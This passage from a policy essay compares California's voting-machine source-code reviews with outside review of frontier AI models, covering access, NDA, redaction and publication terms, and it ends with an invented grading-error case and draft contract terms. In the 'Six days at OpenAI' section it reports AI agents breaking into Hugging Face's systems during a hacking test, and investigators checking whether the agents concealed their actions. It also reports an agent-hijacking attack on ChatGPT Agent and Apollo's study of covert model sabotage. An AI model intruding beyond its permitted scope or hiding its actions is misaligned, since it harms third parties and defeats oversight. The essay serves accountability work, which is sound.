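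This is good evidence that OpenAI does not use its approval to remove everything embarrassing. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a reviewer concluded that an important new model was too dangerous to release, because OpenAI would then have much more to lose.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In them, it argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR has reviewed several of these reports. Reviewing a report differs from testing a model because Anthropic writes the argument and METR judges whether the evidence supports it.

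For the first review, Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work. METR (2025) then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It concluded that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions.

In March 2026, METR did something similar for the report on Claude Opus 4.6. It assessed the redactions on four criteria, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons (METR, 2026). METR published two versions of this review because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. According to METR (2026), an appendix describes the differences between the two. Readers can therefore follow the changes, which they could not do with California's 2016 review of ES&S code.

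When METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI systems that automate research, it saw five passages that were missing from the public report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

Readers of a redacted report can't judge the redactions, so they benefit from the opinion of someone who has seen both versions. But a check of the redactions covers only text that Anthropic wrote and then removed. If Anthropic gives METR important evidence in an interview and never includes it in the report, the public may not learn of it. METR tries to mark where its own conclusions depend on such evidence.

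METR also assessed the risks from internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks the companies for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI allowed a different kind of review after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a hacking test in July 2026. It let three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail.

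On July 29, the parties agreed that the review would cover seven questions about the incident, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident, so the reviewers could not say whether OpenAI had been careless.

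The planned visit lasted two days. OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out the limits of this material, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board.

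The reviewers then tested whether the collection was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They still relied on OpenAI's word that it had not redacted the transcripts, although they noticed no sign that it had.

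They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated. According to The Decoder, METR had asked for this kind of access to incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. METR accepted no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to read the transcripts.

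OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, apart from a general description of the review's scope and terms. It used this power mainly to protect intellectual property:

- It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The reviewers' private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some in the public report and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets.
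- It removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.
- It removed part of one agent's name, which the report replaces with the word "big" in brackets.

A "redaction summary statement" on the report's first page says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where explicitly noted. The reviewers could have used this statement to warn readers if OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them describe the gap. The report came out on August 26, 28 days after the agreement and ten days after the last visit.

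The reviewers also disclosed that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers who need an invitation to investigate the next incident have a reason to be gentle about the current one, and no contract clause can remove that pressure.

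### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test models before or after release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both relationships as voluntary and reports that the work has included attempts to defeat the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

CAISI also received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI published this account itself.

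Government testers don't depend on developers for their income, and they may know classified facts about weapons that a nonprofit doesn't. But under a voluntary agreement they can't insist on access, so they have less authority over developers than California's Secretary of State had over voting vendors in 2007.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Such embedded evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's.

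Anthropic's first choice, the consulting company Accenture, drew criticism. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic would pay for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

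Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. On October 15, Anthropic announced much more open terms for METR. It also planned three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish | Evaluator |
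|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly | None named in the Reuters report |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff see | Similar to the second level | METR |

Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions.

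Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and METR set the categories of redaction in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from the evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, but it says it will generally try to share this information when an important question depends on it. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on separate projects cannot see what the embedded team sees.

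These terms fix the main weakness in METR's earlier agreements with OpenAI, which was that OpenAI could legally block a conclusion. But Anthropic decides what falls within a category, and METR can only complain. A public complaint from a respected reviewer would be embarrassing, so Anthropic has a reason to make few redactions.

SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Some control is easier to justify in biology, where a published detail could do the most harm. But a right to redact hazardous details would be enough to address that risk, and Anthropic has kept the right to refuse publication altogether. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

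### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's plans began badly when, in October, it dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to reviewers, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

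On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

| Assessor | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | One training run, with access that OpenAI and METR agree |
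| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehavior | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the clearest. It will publish two reports and can list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

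The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it otherwise. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that colleagues had ignored a warning about a model. If OpenAI declined to confirm the story and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and that this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumors and mistakes, but it also gives the company considerable influence over the use of employees' accounts, the kind of evidence that most often reveals a neglected problem.

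OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may approach. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

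Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the grounds on which OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo: "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The last two are the familiar grounds of security and trade secrets. Technical infeasibility could cover almost any information that is hard to extract, and an outsider would struggle to check such a claim.

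The critics are right that this falls short of Altman's promise. Employees don't normally need permission to speak to one another. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, and thezvi notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Even so, the assessors will examine training records and unreleased models that outsiders have rarely seen, and Apollo's right to describe gaps in its evidence improves on the standard NDA.

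### The terms compared

No law or court compelled access in any of these five cases:

| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | METR on Anthropic's risk reports | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR inside Anthropic | Apollo inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who arranged it** | OpenAI and METR | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
| **What gives access** | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement, after a public promise | Voluntary agreement, after a public promise |
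| **Who decides what to publish** | OpenAI must approve | Anthropic redacts its own report; its power over METR's text is unclear | The reviewers, subject to OpenAI's redactions | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on interviews |
| **What may stay private** | Anything non-public | Passages of the report and supporting evidence | Anything non-public except the scope and terms | Categories fixed in advance: security, commercial | Confidential information: security, commercial |
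| **Publication deadline** | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

In October, METR asked developers to agree to timely publication, according to Reuters. Without an agreed publication date, even a reviewer with excellent rights may publish after the developer has released the model.

### Promises and legal duties

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a White House document that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary. A company that broke the commitment would face criticism rather than a legal penalty. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support this commitment.

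California enacted a transparency law, SB 53, in 2025. Before or when a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and state to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require the developer to hire an evaluator, or anyone to publish the evaluator's report. Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

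The European Union's AI Act goes further on access. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and try to reduce serious risks. If a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it has complied, the European Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses. This is the closest current equivalent to California's power over voting vendors. But the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and it does not require them to publish what the experts find.

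A voluntary EU code of practice lets developers show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. They also agree to publish summaries of their safety reports where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, but they can leave out security details and sensitive commercial information. Because the developer writes the summary, the public may learn of an outside evaluator's findings only in the developer's words.

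## Which parts of the voting precedent carry over to AI evaluation review?

California's publication terms could carry over to AI evaluation review almost unchanged, because two parties can write them into any contract. The state's power over vendors is harder to copy, since neither the United States nor the European Union makes developers obtain official approval before they release a general-purpose AI model. AI evaluations also raise problems that voting software did not. Models change often, and publishing a test can ruin it or help someone cause harm.

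### Who has compared the two?

Bieber (2025), in *Creating a regulatory ecosystem*, makes the most direct comparison, proposing California's certification of voting technology as a blueprint for regulating AI. California began funding new equipment through a state board in 2002, set up an office to test voting systems in 2005 and issued its own standards in 2014. It also holds public hearings on test results. Bieber argues that a similar process, which officials can repeat as products change, could work for AI.

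He admits that voting technology changes more slowly than AI and depends more on hardware. Another difficulty is that, by his own dates, nine years passed between the founding of the testing office and its first standards. His subject is certification as a whole, so he does not discuss NDAs or who controlled the reviewers' reports.

The law article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses voting machines as a warning. In 2005, North Carolina required vendors to place their source code in escrow. Diebold fought the rule in court and eventually left the state rather than comply. North Carolina kept its rule and Diebold lost the state's business, though the article presents the episode as a victory for trade secrets over transparency.

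Other writers compare AI with software security in general:

- Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, borrow the "safe harbor", a company's promise not to sue security researchers who act in good faith. They want AI companies to promise this and to stop suspending such researchers' accounts.
- Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask what AI can learn from decades of argument about secrecy in computer security. They mention elections only in passing. (Peter Hall is not the Joseph Lorenzo Hall who studied voting contracts.)
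- Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw lessons from six fields, including aviation, financial auditing and penetration testing, which closely resembles a red team test. Voting is not among the six.

None of these works compares the access and publication terms of the voting reviews with those for AI evaluations, so the comparison below is original except where it cites a source.

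### The power to insist on a review

Bowen could insist on a review because election offices were the vendors' only customers in California and could use only systems she had approved. She arranged the review through a university, so vendors did not choose the reviewers.

Several public bodies could commission AI reviews in a similar way. The British and American institutes already test models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has published best practices for outside evaluators. But access still depends largely on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", so each company judges when it needs one.

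A commissioning body would also need money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. No reviewer would then depend on one company's fee. But if the Forum also chose the reviewers, the companies under review would still collectively be the client. California avoided this problem because the state and the university chose the reviewers, even though the vendors paid.

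Other business between a reviewer and a developer can also create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Critics of Anthropic's plan to use Accenture were worried about the same kind of conflict.

The power to refuse approval is the largest gap. AI developers sell to millions of private customers, so a government that stopped buying a model would hurt its maker much less than decertification hurt a voting vendor. The EU can at least demand access and fine a developer that refuses. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, draft EU rules would extend this access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. That is more access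 than California's code readers had, since they could not compile Sequoia's software. The rules would help officials examine a model, but developers would still not have to wait for approval.

Two California bills address the supply of reviewers. One sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors (MLex, 2026). A California State Assembly committee noted that an earlier version of the auditor bill did not require audits. A register can help developers find a competent auditor, but it doesn't give reluctant developers a reason to hire one.

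In California, the power to withdraw approval quickly produced access and new precautions, but repairs took much longer. *The Right to Vote Securely*, a law review article, observes that researchers documented serious flaws in touchscreens throughout the 2000s, yet reform was slow because vendors and officials had no legal duty to fix them. An AI law that copied only the power to order reviews might also expose flaws without getting them fixed quickly.

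### Terms fixed before access

Reviewers can negotiate publication terms without a special law, as New Jersey's experts did. METR's October 2026 agreement with Anthropic suggests that a respected AI evaluator has some of the same bargaining power. Less famous evaluators probably have little, because a developer can invite someone else.

Evaluators also negotiate without knowing what terms others have obtained. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators almost always work under confidential contracts written case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms governing publication. California posted its contract with the university online, so anyone could check the reviewers' freedom to publish and copy the clause that granted it.

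An Australian case suggests the harm that bad NDA terms can do. *Security analysis of the Australian Capital Territory's eVACS* (2024) examines a paperless voting system used in Canberra. The researchers write that a strict NDA prevented them from doing a similar analysis in 2020. When the territory published the code in early 2024, they had time to report flaws before that year's election, and the developers corrected one of them. Another flaw had already exposed votes from earlier elections, which nobody could undo. The researchers had no NDA in 2024, so the case doesn't show how they would have fared under a fair one.

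Hall and colleagues write that ordinary software companies that hire outside security auditors often commit in advance to publishing the report. An AI developer could make the same commitment now, without waiting for a government.

The contract must also settle who decides whether a reviewer has broken it. Longpre and colleagues found that the safe harbors Meta and Anthropic offered in early 2024 gave the companies "sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues propose removing that discretion and letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Their proposal concerns people who test public models, but an invited reviewer needs the same protection.

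### A public report and a private annex

The voting reviewers could divide their findings this way because readers could understand most flaws without seeing the code. AI reviewers can often do the same. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits. A summary by the UK AI Security Institute makes exceptions for hazardous data about weapons or hacking and for methods of defeating a model's safeguards.

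Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division, with a summary or redacted report for the public and the full report for the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator. Including a regulator only sometimes is a weakness. California's annexes went to a state that could act on them, but under a private agreement an AI developer may be the only recipient. If the developer ignores a serious finding, nobody else has the details needed to challenge it. An AI annex should therefore go to at least one recipient outside the company, such as a government institute.

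### A deadline tied to a decision

California's timetable worked because it depended on the election calendar, which no vendor controlled. An AI developer sets its own release date and can change it at short notice, so a fixed publication date for the review might fall weeks after people have started using the model.

AI contracts could instead tie publication to an event, for example by letting reviewers publish after 30 days or on the day of release, whichever came first. A developer could still hurry the release, but doing so would not keep the report secret past that day.

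The relevant decision may also come before release. Developers use new models internally, sometimes to help build the next ones, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. A deadline based only on public release would miss these risks.

Publication should also leave people time to respond, which California's code reports barely did. Bieber notes that Brazil lets computer experts appointed by the political parties inspect voting code a year before an election. A year is unrealistic for AI because the final model may not exist until shortly before release. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders rarely get access to a model more than a few weeks before launch. Even one week between the report and the release would be an improvement.

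### Public notice of limits

AI reviewers already disclose the limits of their reviews fairly well. METR, Redwood and Apollo all secured the right to tell readers about gaps in their evidence at OpenAI, much as the Sequoia reviewers described the limits of their work.

A list of omissions is still hard for an outsider to use. Hall and colleagues recommend a description precise enough that anyone who thinks of a new threat can tell whether the designers considered it. A reviewer could apply the same test to a report. For example, "We did not examine internal use" is clearer than "our scope was limited".

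Brundage and colleagues suggest four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, which Brundage and colleagues say is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. If the level were on the front page, readers could quickly see how much the auditor had taken on trust. It could also mislead them, because a company might advertise the level as if it measured the safety of its model. Financial auditors already have this problem, since the public often believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud.

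### Models change between versions

A certified voting system stayed the same until the state approved a new version. This delayed repairs, but it gave reviewers a fixed version to study. An AI model can change during the review. Brundage and colleagues report that developers have updated models partway through an evaluation, which invalidated the earlier results, and have substituted weaker versions without notice when their computers were overloaded. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

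Diebold complained that critics had studied an old version. That complaint would be much stronger from an AI developer. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers need continued access to a model that does not change. Reviewers can also record the exact version, run automatic checks for changes in the model's behavior, and state which changes would make their findings out of date.

A review of an evaluation method should stay relevant longer than a review of a model. If a grading program marks good answers as bad, it may make the same mistake with the next five models. In voting systems, too, flaws in the basic design persisted from one version to the next.

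### The test itself can be dangerous

A flaw in a voting machine mattered only while counties used the machine, and the vendor could in principle repair it. But a detailed question about making a dangerous virus remains dangerous whatever the developer does to its model. The 90-day secrecy period that Longpre and colleagues describe as usual in software security is based on the assumption that the company can fix the problem in that time. Hall and colleagues cite the suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI, partly because vulnerabilities there are also hard to fix.

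AI evaluation contracts need to set a date for the public report, but they may need to keep a hazardous annex private indefinitely. New Jersey eventually released every redacted page, which would be a poor model for a test about biological weapons.

Harmless test questions can also need protection. Hall and colleagues write that they know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful when people learn how it works. Reading a voting machine's code did not make the machine count less accurately, but an AI test can lose its value even if only the developer sees it, because the developer could train on it. Brundage and colleagues say companies often refuse to promise not to train on evaluation data.

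Public checking is harder for AI evaluations than it was for voting machines, which an outsider could occasionally buy second-hand. A second reviewer with access to the same annex can partly replace public checking. Reviewers could also publish the questions from a harmless test once the developer retires it.

### Reviewers need computers and staff

Sequoia's reviewers needed a locked room, ordinary computers and time, but reviewers who want to rerun an AI evaluation may need a lot of computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are putting pressure on outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues write that developers sometimes set very low limits on how many requests an evaluator can send, and that technical faults may appear only after hours of testing.

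The developer usually controls these resources, so it can slow a review without refusing anything. A low request limit could delay reviewers as much as ES&S's late delivery did in California. Reviewers may also need help from the developer's staff, because even the makers of an AI system find it hard to understand. A contract should specify the request limit and the staff help before the work starts.

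According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with what matters to the decision. For a safety threshold, that may mean checking how the answers were marked before paying to rerun the model.

### A good evaluation is harder to prove than a bad one

Like the voting reviewers, AI reviewers can show a flaw much more easily than the absence of flaws. Brundage and colleagues write that the worst behavior found in an evaluation sets only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. The evaluation may also measure the wrong thing. Reviewers can confirm that a developer scored every answer correctly and still not know whether the questions reveal a dangerous ability.

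A narrow question helps, as it did in Sarasota County. AI reviewers could say, "We found no marking errors in this test", and give the sample size. They should not let a company restate that as "independent experts found the model safe". An error that changes a result is easier to report, as the following case shows.

### An invented case: a score of 38 percent

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a new model with 200 secret questions about laboratory work on dangerous microbes. The developer's safety rules require stronger safeguards before release if the model scores 42 percent or more. The developer reports a score of 38 percent, or 76 correct answers.

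The reviewers choose 100 of the answers at random, and biologists mark them again without seeing the original marks. The biologists find that the developer's grading program marked 12 correct answers as wrong and no wrong answers as right.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers marked wrong in the sample | 12 ÷ 100 | 12% |
| Estimated number in the whole test | 12% × 200 | 24 |
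| Corrected score | (76 + 24) ÷ 200 | 50% |
| Margin of error, at 95% confidence | 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100 × 100 ÷ 199) | About 4.5 percentage points |
| Likely range | 50% ± 4.5 points | Roughly 45% to 55% |

The fraction 100 ÷ 199 shrinks the margin because the reviewers checked half of the answers, so only the other half is uncertain.

Correcting the 12 known errors raises the total to 88 correct answers, or 44 percent, which is above the threshold even if the program made no such mistakes in the unchecked half. The score would fall below 42 percent only if the unchecked half contained at least five wrong answers marked right. If the test had exactly five, the chance that a randomly chosen half would include none of them is about 3 percent.

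The developer might have one good objection if it had set the threshold by giving human experts the same test and marking their answers with the same faulty program. The experts' scores would then also be too low, and 42 percent might be the wrong threshold. But the reviewers find that people marked the experts' answers by hand, so the objection fails.

The reviewers then divide their findings:

| Sentence in the public report | Matching detail in the private annex |
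|---|---|
| "The developer reported 38 percent on a secret test of 200 questions, below its threshold of 42 percent." | The questions and the model's answers |
| "We marked a random 100 answers again. The grading program had marked 12 correct answers wrong and no wrong answers right." | The 12 answers, with the biologists' reasons for accepting them |
| "The program rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key." | The faulty part of the program and a correction |
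| "The corrected score is about 50 percent, probably between 45 and 55 percent. The model has crossed the threshold." | The full calculation and the list of sampled questions |
| "We did not assess whether this test predicts what someone could do in a real laboratory." | Technical notes on the test's possible weaknesses |

Nobody could use the public sentences to grow a microbe or copy the model. The developer has already published one score, so it can't easily argue that a corrected score is a trade secret. But under terms like those in OpenAI's standard contract, it could still block the fourth sentence, which is the one the public most needs.

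### Draft terms for the invented case

The following terms would secure publication. A lawyer would have to adapt them to a particular country.

1. The commissioning body chooses the reviewers and receives both the public report and the annex. The developer pays the body a fee that both agree before the work begins.
2. Within ten days of signing, the developer supplies the questions, answers, grading program, threshold rules and exact version of the model. It keeps that version available until the public report appears. It also provides an agreed amount of computing power and a member of staff to answer questions.
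3. The reviewers write the public report and the annex. The developer has ten days to read the draft and point out errors. It may ask the reviewers to move only three kinds of material to the annex: test questions and answers, details that would help someone cause harm, and trade secrets it listed before the work began.
4. The developer may not remove the reported score, the corrected score, the method of checking, the threshold, the reviewers' conclusions or their account of what they could not examine.
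5. If the two sides disagree about a passage, an arbitrator named in the contract decides within seven days. The reviewers may publish everything else on time and mark the gap.
6. The reviewers may publish 30 days after delivering the draft. If the developer releases the model, begins using it internally or cancels the review before then, they may publish their findings that day, without the material described in term 3.
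7. The reviewers may say what they asked for and did not receive, and how each redaction affects their conclusions.
8. An independent custodian keeps a sealed copy of the evidence for three years.
9. The developer may not sue the reviewers or close their accounts for work that follows these terms. The arbitrator decides whether it did.
10. The developer and the reviewers publish this contract when they sign it.

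Term 6 adapts California's 45-day clause and also covers cancelled work, which that clause left unclear. Term 5 treats disputed passages as the New Jersey judge did. Term 8 preserves the kind of evidence that California's red teams had to erase.

Suppose the reviewers deliver their draft on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to object, and it asks them to remove the sentence about differently worded answers. The arbitrator must rule by March 18. The reviewers can publish on March 31, or on March 20 if the developer releases the model that day. With a March 20 release, customers would get the model and the corrected score at the same time. Giving them the score first would require another contract term, delaying the release until a week after publication. Developers would probably resist that term more than any other, and without a law like California's, a commissioning body could not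 make them accept it.
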